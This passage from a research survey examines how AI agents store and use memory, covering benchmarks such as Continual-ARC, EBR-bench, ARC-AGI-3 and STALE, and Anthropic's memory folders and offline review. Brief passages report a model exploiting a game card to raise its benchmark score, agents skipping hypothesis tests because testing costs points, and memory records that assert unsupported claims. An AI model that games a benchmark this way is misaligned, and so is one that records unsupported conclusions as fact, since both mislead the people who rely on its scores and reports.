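This analysis is some evidence against the idea that agents ignore their lessons, because an agent that follows a lesson into the wrong part of a website is acting on it. Some of the failures would have happened anyway, since agents sometimes fail a task on a second try, but the rest suggest that lessons help in some cases and mislead in others. If so, corrupting the lessons could leave average performance about the same.

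The researchers also looked for a bias inside the model. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. For head $h$ in layer $l$, they calculated

$$I_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{T} \odot \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|,$$

where $A_{h,l}$ holds the attention weights, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's error on its output, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A piece of text scores highly if the model attends to it and a small change in that attention would affect the output. On household tasks with Qwen3-32B, the lessons scored low in every layer and past trajectories had a moderate score. The agent's current attempt dominated the later layers.

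The lessons scored low whether they were intact, corrupted or irrelevant. The model may give recent text more weight than advice, or it may have taken the lessons into account but they contained nothing useful. Testing lessons already known to be useful would distinguish between these explanations.

Their remaining explanation is that a model may already know enough for the task that past experience adds nothing. This is plausible for exam questions that a model usually gets right, but less convincing for Musique, where the model missed half of the questions. Perhaps past Musique questions don't contain the facts needed to answer the next one.

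### Why removing lessons can hurt when corrupting them does not

ReasoningBank gives the agent lessons without trajectories, so trajectories can't distract it from the lessons. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, the agent's success rate fell on all four groups of WebArena tasks they tested. But when they corrupted the lessons, or replaced them with unrelated text or meaningless symbols, the agent did about as well as it had with the original lessons, and sometimes slightly better.

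They suggest that the agent may benefit from superficial features, such as a block of text in that position. A more concrete explanation is that the instructions around the lessons make the agent state at each step whether it will use each one, which may lead it to think more carefully about its next action even when the lesson is gibberish. If removing the lessons also removes this instruction, the agent loses the benefit of both. GPT-4o's results on the Game of 24 fit this explanation, since Dynamic Cheatsheet's instructions raised its score even with an empty document.

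Generic advice may also work as well as retrieved advice on many websites. For example, a reminder to use precise search terms suits almost any online shop. That could explain why unrelated text did no harm, but not why symbols also did no harm.

Comparing an agent with memory to one without it measures the combined effect of the lessons and anything else added with the memory, such as instructions. To find out whether the lessons help, a researcher also needs to test an agent with the same instructions but nothing useful in its memory.

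### Puzzles that return with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) presents a test that includes such a version. It uses grid puzzles with hidden rules, much like those in ARC-AGI Stream. The agent meets each of 25 rules eight times over 200 rounds, with gaps during which a rule does not appear. Because the input is new every time, the agent can't reuse an old answer, but it could solve the puzzle at once if it remembered the rule.

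At the start of a round, the agent sees the rule's identifier and one input grid. It can request up to eight examples of the rule at work and give up to eight wrong answers, each of which uses one unit of a 16-unit budget. A puzzle it never solves counts as the full 16 units. An agent that requests three examples and makes one mistake before succeeding uses 4 units, or 25 percent of its budget. Each round starts a new conversation, and only what the agent's software has stored carries over.

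The comparison is a second run by the same agent with its store wiped before every puzzle. If the wiped agent spends $U_0$ on average and the agent with its store spends $U$, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}.$$

The researchers measured this after the 200 rounds, on 100 new puzzles with familiar rules and 100 with rules the agent had never seen.

GPT-6 Luna ran in three publicly available agent programs, hermes-agent, prime-agent and openclaw. The agent was told in the programs' instructions that puzzles would recur and that examples cost money, but it had to decide for itself what to store. None of the programs produced a measurable saving.

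The problem for hermes-agent was the content of its skills. It loaded skills on 175, 175 and 174 of its 175 returns to a familiar rule, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. But most of them described how to approach puzzles in general, so the agent still had to buy examples to work out the rule. It also ran code only about two or three times per puzzle, versus 8 to 15 when its store was wiped.

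At low effort, hermes-agent kept some files about particular puzzles and retrieved one on 46 returns to a puzzle. It solved 52 percent of those puzzles, compared with 81 percent of the others. The files may not have caused the lower success rate. The program reviews its work after long turns with many tool calls, so it was more likely to write files about hard puzzles.

We can learn less from the other two programs about how agents use lessons, because hardly any lessons reached the agent. In 600 sessions with prime-agent, GPT-6 Luna never saved an entry where later sessions could read it. openclaw's scheduled process for promoting memories never promoted one.

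GLM-5.3 Flash used prime-agent differently and wrote down a rule in words for every puzzle. But the program displayed at most six entries at the start of a round, and picked them before the agent knew which puzzle was coming. The right rule appeared on 40 of the 154 returns for which one existed:

| | Rule displayed | Rule not displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | 40 | 114 |
| Examples bought per puzzle | 0.88 | 2.11 |
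| Budget spent | 10.6% | 23.7% |
| Puzzles solved | 40 | 108 |

The displays were not randomly assigned, so the puzzles in the two columns may differ in difficulty. Still, the agent spent less than half as much with the rule as without it, and without the rule it spent about as much as the version whose memory had been wiped. These rules were condensed experience too. GLM seems to have acted on them because they answered the question it was working on, which a general tip about analysing grids could not do.

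### A working program for each puzzle

Lenton and colleagues then told the agents to write a Python program for each rule, check it against the examples, save it under the puzzle's name, and look for it when the puzzle returned. With this guidance, the three agent programs running GPT-6 Luna at high effort cut their spending on familiar rules by 62 to 72 percent. GLM with prime-agent cut its spending by 74 percent, compared with 25 percent over three runs without the guidance.

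Part of any improvement could come from the guidance itself, because checking an answer with code prevents mistakes even when the agent remembers nothing. The researchers therefore gave the same guidance to agents whose stores had been wiped. For prime-agent at low effort, the guidance alone saved 5.0 percent of the full budget, and keeping the store saved another 12.2 percent. Across the three programs and three effort levels, keeping the store saved an additional 7.6 to 13.3 percent of the budget, so the stored content clearly mattered in this case.

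Asking agents to write down anything useful, without telling them what, had mixed results. GPT-6 Luna at high effort saved 42 percent with prime-agent but nothing measurable with the other two. openclaw wrote between 47 and 84 notes, depending on the effort level, but almost never read the one about the puzzle it was working on.

A much simpler method did better than most of these agents. It stored the examples the model had bought and showed them again for free when the puzzle returned. This saved 44 percent with GLM and 37 percent with Qwen3.5-9B, without recording any rules. As in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the original evidence was more useful than most of what agents wrote about it.

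A correct program did not guarantee success either. In one version, GLM wrote the programs and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had to use them. Qwen opened the right puzzle's program in 30 of the last 50 rounds. The program produced the correct grid for 27 of those puzzles, but Qwen solved only 17 of them. In two rounds, it ran a correct program on a grid it had copied wrongly. Qwen also had trouble finding the files. When the researchers put all 71 of GLM's saved files into the prompt, Qwen's saving on familiar rules rose from 34 to 64 percent.

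None of this helped much with unfamiliar rules. The researchers gave GLM the 131 basic functions underlying the familiar rules, since new puzzles use the same kinds of operation, but GLM used them in fewer than a tenth of its attempts and saved nothing measurable. Stored functions could not have eliminated the whole cost, because an agent still has to buy examples to find out what an unfamiliar rule is. Training Qwen's weights to imitate GLM's work helped more, saving 29 percent on unfamiliar rules.

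*Continual-ARC* makes finding the right program unusually easy, because every puzzle has an identifier. An upgrade to a different library would have no label pointing to the relevant lesson. The researchers also ran openclaw without configuring its memory search in the basic test. Some of prime-agent's built-in skills failed to load, but replaying some of its runs with those skills working made no clear difference.

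Some evidence suggests that reusable procedures help in other settings. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) found that maintaining explicit skills worked about as well on average as keeping earlier work in the context, and better on tasks that needed a repeatable procedure or precise output. Karten reports in *Continual Harness* that 62 percent of one agent's actions across 25 games came from saved skills. That agent was acting on what it had saved, though hermes-agent's results show that a high rate of reuse does not establish a benefit.

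### Learning a board game by playing it

A model may do better on a later task because it is stronger, rather than because it learned from earlier ones. The research organisation Epoch AI tries to separate the two with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated and fairly obscure card-based board game. Models can keep notes from one game to the next. The opening part of the game has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

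Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no sign of improvement over up to 30 games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but did so from the beginning. They also kept making the same kind of mistake. Threats in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck is empty. Both models lost about 2.1 cards a round to threats, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

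Written advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. After publication, Epoch AI replaced this guide with one containing step-by-step instructions, and the gain was larger. The models may have had difficulty turning general strategy into moves, as GPT-6 Luna did with its general puzzle skills. A detailed guide also leaves less to work out, so its effect is little evidence of whether a model could have written it.

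Later in July, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* introduced a direct measure of learning. In one run, the model plays ten games and receives the better score of the last two. In a separate run, it plays only two games and receives the better score. The learning score is the difference between these two results. A capable model that completes 12 objectives both with and without practice therefore has a learning score of zero.

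Results have changed quickly since the launch. Learning scores in July were near zero or negative. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten games than after two, and other frontier models gained two or three. In a newer Epoch AI analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5's earlier gain makes "first" debatable, but the July scores no longer describe the best models.

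The comparison with people may overstate how much they learned. Epoch AI calculated human learning from the difference between each player's first two and last two games, because a person can't start afresh for a separate two-game run. Players knew that their early games would not count, which may have lowered their starting scores.

High scores can also come from finding a single trick. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it exploited a card that lets players skip much of the game's planning. The best human player had exploited the same card. Epoch AI has since banned it so that the benchmark measures more than whether a model finds that trick.

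### What a sound test of memory needs

The most basic requirement is a no-memory baseline on the same tasks. Comparing performance on early and later tasks is not enough, because the later ones may be harder. In *Continual-ARC*, a simple agent with no memory spent 3 to 16 percentage points more of its budget on returning puzzles than on first encounters. Without a baseline, a useful memory could look harmful. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) also uses a gain measure to separate learning from prior ability.

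An agent with its store wiped can be too weak a baseline. Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles in prime-agent with its store wiped, but 31 in a plain loop without the agent software. Some of what an agent appears to learn in such a set-up may be how to cope with awkward software. Lenton and colleagues therefore also compare submitted systems with the model on its own. For lessons stored as text, a further test with the usual instructions and an empty or meaningless store would show how much the lessons' content contributes.

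One learning run is not enough either, because results vary between runs. Over three runs of the same puzzle series, GLM with prime-agent saved 12, 29 and 37 percent on familiar rules. Measuring this variation requires rebuilding the memory store from scratch for each run, since repeated tests of one finished store don't capture it.

The tasks must also give the agent something to reuse. If ten software upgrades have nothing in common, a tester can't learn anything about memory from a flat success rate. *AgentCL* (2026) arranges tasks so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones are useful later, and compares these series with ordinary ones, where earlier work may not help. In a test built around the glob upgrade, a later project might need the replacement script from an earlier one. A tester could then see whether the agent found it, ran it and finished with less work than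 the wiped agent.

Success rates alone miss some of the benefit of retrieved lessons, because an agent may solve the same tasks with fewer examples, steps or tokens, and they can also miss losses. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) argues for following an agent through a long series of tasks and checking that new experience has not displaced what it could do before. Gaps between related tasks also help reveal losses, because a later update may overwrite a lesson that was still in the agent's notes file an hour after it was learned.

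A test should measure what the agent does. Many memory benchmarks test agents with questions about earlier conversations or documents, but an agent could correctly answer that `globSync` replaced `glob.sync` and still leave the old call in a test file. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) has agents carry out a series of machine-learning projects and measures how earlier work changes their starting point, the experiments they try and their final results. MemoryArena, another benchmark from 2026, links tasks across sessions, so an agent must use what it learned in one session to choose its actions in a later one. Agents that came close to full marks on an older recall test did poorly on MemoryArena.

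## How well do frontier agents manage their own memory files?

Recent frontier models seem to choose what to remember much better than models from early 2025 did. In tests for Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5's average score on a series of database questions rose from 0.655 to 0.838 when the model could keep notes between questions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran these tests itself, and several of them used only a single game or a few dozen questions. In a set of games with unstated rules, some agent systems with memory have scored far higher than the model alone, but they add so many other parts that their scores don't show how much memory contributed.

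### Ordinary files and a background review

Many experience stores from 2023 to 2025 needed special software to score, rank or merge their records. Several products now give the agent a folder of text files, which it reads, edits and deletes with the same tools it uses for code. The program loads a short index at the start of each conversation, and the agent opens other files when it needs them. Between conversations, a background process rereads old work and tidies the folder.

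Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index, MEMORY.md, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's article. After the glob upgrade, the index might contain the line "glob: see libraries/glob.md", and that file would hold the replacement script and the test command.

People can open and correct an agent's memory files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service for businesses in which several agents can share a memory store, some with write access and others with read-only access. A log records which agent and session produced each memory. The log helps developers trace a bad note to its source, but only after someone notices that the note is bad.

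Other companies have similar designs. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory* describes blocks of text that the program inserts into the system prompt and that the agent can search and rewrite. In Xiaomi's MiMo, a background process writes the memory, while the main agent can only read it and add to a scratchpad, according to kenhuangus in the newsletter *Agentic AI*.

### Four layers and an offline review

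Anthropic uses "memory" to mean only what Claude learns from experience and keeps between sessions, which excludes training and compaction. A Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), describes the four layers of this memory. The last column of the table below applies them to the glob upgrade.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The original record of requests, actions and results | All forty steps, with the output of every command |
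| Notes | Observations, rules and plans that the agent judged important | "Search the test files for old calls too" |
| Linked pages | Pages on single topics with links between them, as in a wiki | A page on library upgrades that links to the glob notes |
| Injected context | Short text that the program loads at the start of every session | A line in the index pointing to that page |

An agent doesn't have to search for injected context or even know that it exists. But the context uses tokens in every session, and any mistake in it reaches every session too. The agent also may not follow an instruction that has been loaded. 机器之心 notes a warning in Claude Code's documentation that the agent follows longer instruction files less reliably.

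"Dreaming" is Anthropic's name for an offline review in which a model rereads transcripts and notes while the agent is idle. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, lists its five jobs: correcting notes, building linked pages, moving valuable information into the injected layer, organising memory around a goal, and filling gaps left by earlier sessions. The name compares the process to human sleep, but 박정환 points out that the experiments don't show agents remember as brains do. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version in which developers can let the review change the memory automatically or approve its changes first.

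This is a form of consolidation, but unlike the repeated updating that spoiled GPT-5.4's puzzle memory, an offline review can check a note against the evidence in the transcripts. That should stop some errors from carrying over.

theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that letting agents search their past sessions did not help on software tasks when the agents had other sources of context. Automatic reviews of the transcripts also helped little unless a person took part. This is one company's experience, but the company had built a product on the assumption that past sessions would be useful. Transcripts may be less useful for software than for other work, because the code already preserves most of what a session achieved.

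### Notes on an unfamiliar database

The database task in *Continual Learning Bench* consists of 40 questions about a collection of Amazon product reviews. The database is deliberately confusing. For example, a column called `vrf` holds the verified status, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database stores prices can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, table names and column formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

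The benchmark's gain measure divides the improvement from earlier experience by the largest improvement that was possible:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{sf}} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}.$$

Here $\bar r^{\,\text{sf}}$ is the average reward with earlier experience, $\bar r^{\,\text{sl}}$ is the average without it, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest average possible.

In Anthropic's version, Claude started a new session for each question and kept only its memory folder. After each attempt, it learned the correct answer and could then write a note. The average rewards come from 박정환, and the last column applies the formula with a maximum of 1.

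| Model | Without memory | With memory | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 60% |

Memory cut Opus 5.5's exploratory queries from about five per question to between two and three, assuming Anthropic used the benchmark's scoring and the model answered every question correctly. Opus 5 gained more from memory than the two newer models because it started lower, and all three ended with nearly the same score.

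According to 机器之心, the notes also became more careful from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed once the grader had accepted them, and wrote corrections for those it got wrong. Opus 5 was the first to go through the whole cycle of recording a failure, guessing its cause, testing the guess and writing a rule for later questions. Most of its entries included both the rule and the evidence that it was right. Such an entry gives a later session something to check, unlike an entry with only the words "tests pass".

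An agent that takes notes can beat one with no memory and still do worse than one that keeps the whole conversation in its context. *Continual Learning Bench* compared notes with full history on six kinds of work, with five runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved 25.4 percent of the possible gain with the full history and 18.2 percent with a notepad. ACE, the playbook system from 2025, achieved 8.6 percent and cost $62.80 per full run, more than any other system. Sonnet 4.6 also took the poorest notes of the models in Anthropic's tests, so notes might beat the full history with newer models. Running Opus 5.5 with its full history would settle this for series short enough to fit in the context window.

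The scores are also weak evidence about long use. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), a separate study with the same database, used a 40-question series with the change halfway through and a 30-question series without it. Only the 40-question series tests whether an agent corrects notes that have become false. Both series are much shorter than the 400 steps of ARC-AGI Stream, where frontier agents that managed their own memory improved at first and then declined.

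### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic also had its models play *Pokémon Red*, a long adventure game in which the player explores a map, catches creatures and earns badges. Each model had a folder it could read from and write to. The table compares two of these folders after about 10,000 steps. The amounts of text come from InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026).

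| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of text | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges won | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These files went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and took no actions in the game.

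Fable 5 kept a page of notes with its current goal and plans, directions for different routes, and strategies it had worked out. It left out its money and position, which the screen displays at every turn. Opus 5.5 used a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

Lorica (2026) concludes in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that agents should store what is hard to rediscover. The advice is sensible, but this comparison is weak support for it because it compares only one folder from each model, and Fable 5 is a much newer model that probably also plans better. Giving each model the other's folder and letting both continue playing would show how much the notes themselves matter.

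A short memory folder can also contain a doubtful rule. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Claude added longer pauses between its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three failures, noting that this had worked at once. Each throw depends partly on chance, so the eighth might have succeeded anyway. Claude could have tested the rule by alternating the two rhythms over a few dozen throws.

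### A wrong note about a mountain

One episode from the game shows how an offline review can repair a note. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the earlier route. Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark but recorded it on the wrong side of the mountain, so when it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed and wrote in its notes that Mt. Moon was done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had just walked too far west.

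Anthropic then ran the offline review on the folder containing this error. The reviewing model compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected notes, Claude walked back to the mountain and eventually reached Cerulean City on the far side. In the run with the original notes, it never reached the city. It fell back three times, proposed to stop, and retreated to an earlier town when an automatic reply told it to continue.

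The transcript worked as external feedback because it preserved what the game had displayed. But there was only one pair of runs, and the researchers chose a folder they knew contained an error, so the test shows that the review can fix such a note but not how often it does.

A full test would also count the correct notes that the review spoils. When most notes are right, these can outnumber the ones it fixes, as happened when models revised their own answers. Researchers could measure both rates by planting known errors in many folders and checking every note after the review.

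### Linked pages against search

For a test of linked pages, Anthropic used internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May 2026. The collection holds about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Over as many as 128 sessions, agents running Claude Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and corrected pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the collection and measured the share of grading criteria that the answers met. 机器之心 reports these results:

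| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the wiki together | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did slightly worse than ordinary search. Using both did best, but the 8-point lead over search equals the criteria for about two of the 25 questions, so a different set of 25 could easily give a larger or smaller lead.

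Claude also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question with the wiki than with search alone. Whether the wiki saves tokens overall depends on how often people use it. If each of the 128 sessions took a million tokens, which is an assumption, it would take 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as the sessions used. A company with hundreds of employees might ask that many, but someone with a single project probably wouldn't.

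The wiki helped more when an answer depended on several documents. In a test based on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, Claude answered 24 questions about company mergers. More than half required information from more than one document, and many also required judgment or arithmetic. Claude scored 87 percent with the wiki and 73 percent with search alone. The wiki did not clearly help in another of the benchmark's tasks, where a search could usually find the needed fact in one document.

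In a third task, Claude turned 10 documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes. An agent would have done better to read the originals, since the wiki was longer and could contain new mistakes.

### Do stronger models need less instruction?

Anthropic now gives its frontier models only simple guidance about memory, such as to write a note when asked or when something is clearly worth keeping. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both improved markedly on the database questions just from being told they had a memory folder. When Anthropic told them to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit.

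That result shows that a bad rule can hurt a capable model, but not that good rules have become unnecessary. There was already reason to expect trouble from this rule, because it lets the agent record only failures, and ReasoningBank's agent got most of its improvement on shopping tasks from lessons about successes.

The older Sonnet 4.6 did need instructions. It read its memory before answering in fewer than half of cases, whereas Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6's score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read its files first and to test its guesses about past mistakes. Some of this gain may have come from testing guesses rather than from the notes. Repeating the test with the same instructions and a wiped memory folder would show whether it did.

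Recent models can still need to be told what to store, as GPT-6 Luna did in *Continual-ARC*. Choosing what to store was easier in the database test, because the agent learned the correct answer after every question and could see exactly what was missing from its notes.

Instructions also mattered in one of Anthropic's own tests. Claude had to build a wiki from the contracts in a simulated company purchase and then write a legal brief. The basic instructions didn't identify the contract terms as the most important part. Several agents wrote to one shared table of terms at the same time, overwrote one another's work and left terms out. A brief based on this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts (72 percent) the graders were looking for.

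Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions and build the wiki again. In the new version, one agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms word for word, and coverage rose. Claude found the better instructions itself, which supports Anthropic's view that strong models can work out how to manage memory. But it found them only after grading had revealed the failures, and if the 57 facts used to revise the instructions were also used to test them, part of the improvement may not carry over to other contracts.

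These results suggest that newer Claude models need fewer reminders to read their notes and check their guesses, but still do better when they learn what the task will demand, either from someone's instructions or from a graded attempt. Instructions about what to remember would not by themselves keep agents from overwriting the table. That takes software that stops two agents from changing the same file at once, or a rule that gives each file a single author.

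### Memory in games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of whether an agent can learn by doing. Its public set has 25 games on coloured grids, each with six to ten levels, and the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. Later levels build on rules from earlier ones, so keeping a good record of those rules should help. Every exploratory action lowers the score, so an agent does better if it doesn't have to learn the same thing twice.

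NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO scored 100 percent on the public set with Claude Opus 5, completing all 183 levels. The model's baseline was 30 percent. AVO has persistent memory, but it can also write and run code, and a supervisor steps in when its progress stalls, so the 70-point gain can't be attributed to memory alone. The games are also public, so developers can study them while they build their agents.

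Memory may not account for a fixed share of such a gain, because the parts of the system can depend on one another. Suppose the bare model scores 30, the model with memory 40, the system without memory 60, and the complete system 100. Adding memory to the bare model raises the score by 10 points, but removing it from the complete system lowers the score by 40. An agent gets little use from a program that predicts the game's next state if it loses the program after each level, or from a folder of notes if it can't plan with them. To measure memory's contribution, developers would have to run both comparisons, with several attempts at each game.

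*Schema* (2026) gets closer to separating the parts. Its agent writes what it learns about a game as a program. The same models also played with the benchmark's basic software, which offers no extra tools, and with Claude Code or Codex, which let them keep notes and run code. The comparison between *Schema* and the coding agents is therefore between systems that all have some form of memory.

On one game level, an agent that reasoned in prose kept returning to the rules for connecting pieces and took 1,219 actions, while *Schema*'s agent used a program to list the possible arrangements and took 279. In the game AR25, a version without the planning component passed all 252 checks of how the game responds to actions but needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. It had recorded the right rules but needed more actions because it worked out its moves without a planner.

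In another case, a version without verification wrongly assumed that it could use the game's energy stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this was false, then returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Better storage would have preserved the wrong rule. These cases are single levels chosen to illustrate how the parts work, so they don't show each part's average effect. They suggest that some of the gains in this benchmark come from planning with stored rules and checking them, rather than from storing them.

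An agent can succeed in a game and still write down a wrong rule afterwards. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which examines 100 plays of the public games by a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, points out that several explanations can fit a completed level. If a door opens just after the agent touches a switch, the switch may have opened it, or the door may open after a fixed number of moves. An agent that records the first explanation as confirmed may get through that level and fail a later one. Testing the second explanation would take extra actions and lower the agent's benchmark score, which gives it a reason to skip the test.

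## Can an agent tell whether a remembered conclusion is justified and still true?

An agent can reliably check a remembered conclusion only if its program also stores the reasons for it, which most memory systems don't do. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that remembered which software packages and other items had passed verification. The agent still published an item in 62 percent of cases where something the item depended on had since failed. When the program recorded dependencies, the figure fell to 0.3 percent. This method depends on the quality of the records, however, and language models often miss dependencies or record conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

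### A release decision that outlives its reason

Suppose the agent finishes the glob upgrade on Monday and leaves five records in its memory. On Wednesday, a colleague switches the archive format from zip to tar.

| Record from Monday | Rests on | After Wednesday's change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The archive format is zip | The configuration file | Out of date |
| 2. The archive tests pass | 1 | Needs a new test run |
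| 3. The reports tests pass | Nothing else here | Still holds |
| 4. Both modules work with the new glob | 2 and 3 | Unsupported until 2 holds again |
| 5. Version 2.0 is ready to publish | 4 | Unsupported until 4 holds again |

All five records still describe Monday accurately. The format was zip, both sets of tests passed, and the agent did judge the release ready. But nobody has tested the archive module with tar, so the release decision has lost part of its support. The decision may still be right, because the tests may well pass with tar too. Rerunning the archive tests would show whether it holds, and the reports tests don't need another run.

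On Friday, the user asks the agent to publish version 2.0. The program searches its memory for text that resembles the request and finds record 5, and perhaps record 4. A note about the tar format has almost nothing in common with the request, so it may rank far down the list. Similarity search finds records on the same subject, so it can miss a premise that is about a very different subject from the conclusion it supports.

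Wang, Wu and colleagues write the condition for an item $v$ to pass at time $t$ as

$$\text{pass}_t(v) = \text{own}_t(v) \wedge \bigwedge_{u \in P(v)} \text{pass}_t(u).$$

Here $\text{own}_t(v)$ means that nothing is wrong with $v$ itself, and $P(v)$ is the set of things $v$ directly depends on, all of which must also pass. The same rule applies to each of them, so a change to record 1 reaches record 5 through records 2 and 4.

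### Finding the new fact may not be enough

Even if the program retrieves the note about tar, the agent may not act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, so the assistant should stop planning cycling commutes.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine language models tested, answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognised 92 percent of the changes if asked about them directly. If the question assumed that the old fact was still true, it corrected the assumption only 30 percent of the time. When one fact had to change because of another, as with the leg and the cycling, it recognised 69 percent of the changes if asked directly and corrected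 the assumption 14 percent of the time. The request "Publish version 2.0" resembles the questions that contain an assumption, because it assumes that the version is ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

An outdated fact can also mislead a model that has been given the current one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small Qwen models four numbered statements per question and told them that later statements replace earlier ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated fact took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for Qwen3-14B, and every new error repeated the outdated fact.

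Part of the effect may come from facts the models learned in training. The invented updates often contradicted real facts, for example by naming Thomas Kyd instead of Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. A model might fail to adopt that update even if it has no general bias toward older statements.

It seems safer for the program to decide which facts are current before the model uses them. CUPMem, a system by Chao and colleagues, does this whenever new information arrives by marking old entries as active, stale or unknown. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on *STALE* from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests, such as planning a commute, CUPMem scored 32 and 43 percent on the two kinds of change, below Gemini's 71 and 55 percent.

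### Was the record supported when the agent wrote it?

A record can also be unjustified from the start. One safeguard is to store its provenance, meaning where it came from. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) give each item an origin, a creation time and a pointer to the evidence, and they let the agent cite only items it has opened. They argue that this makes fabrication impossible. It prevents the agent from citing unopened or invented sources, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real source it has opened.

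Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 records that language models had written from long conversations. They first compared each record with the passages the model had cited for it, then added up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation. The cited passages alone failed to support 42.5 percent of the records in one collection and 51.0 percent in the other. In both collections, the extra passages supplied the missing support for about 60 percent of these records. A checker that looked only at citations would therefore reject many records that the conversation supports.

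About a fifth of all records remained unsupported even with the extra passages. Some combined true details into a false claim. In one conversation, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, and a separate passage described her friends and contacts as supportive. The model recorded that she was building the academy with their support, but neither passage showed that work had begun or that anyone was helping.

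To catch such errors, Liu and Zhao split a record $m$ into the set $\mathcal{O}(m)$ of claims, relations and qualifications it needs. The evidence $E$ supports the record only if it supports every one of them:

$$Y(m,E) = \mathbf{1}[\,E \text{ supports } o \text{ for every } o \in \mathcal{O}(m)\,].$$

"The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved, that they had a new job, and that the job was the reason. In the release example, the agent might read that the archive tests passed and that the archive format is tar, then write "the archive tests pass with tar". Both facts have sources, but no test run has both used tar and passed.

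Three open-weight models then decided which records to accept. Each table cell shows the share of unsupported records accepted (lower is better), followed by the share of supported records accepted.

| Model | Citations only | More passages | More passages, each part considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.6% / 90.4% | 80.8% / 90.1% | 76.9% / 90.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7% / 83.7% | 76.9% / 97.1% | 59.0% / 93.9% |
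| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% / 94.6% | 89.7% / 97.4% | 88.5% / 97.4% |

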